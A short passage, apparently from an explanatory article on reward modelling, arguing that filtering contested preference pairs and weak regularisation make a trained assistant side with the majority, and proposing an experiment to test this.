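Filtering makes the trained model more one-sided in both rows. But when the penalty is weak, even a reward model that predicts the votes perfectly produces a language model that nearly always sides with the majority. Keeping contested pairs in the data is therefore not enough to make an assistant acknowledge disagreement. The reward must also favour responses that do so. Real training seldom reaches the optimum assumed here, and developers also use written principles and other data that may weaken or strengthen the effect.

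Researchers could test the suspicion by extending the experiment above to train one assistant with each reward model, keeping η the same, and ask each assistant the same contested questions many times. If filtering causes overconfidence, the assistant whose reward model was trained on filtered data should take one side more often and mention disagreement less often than the others.
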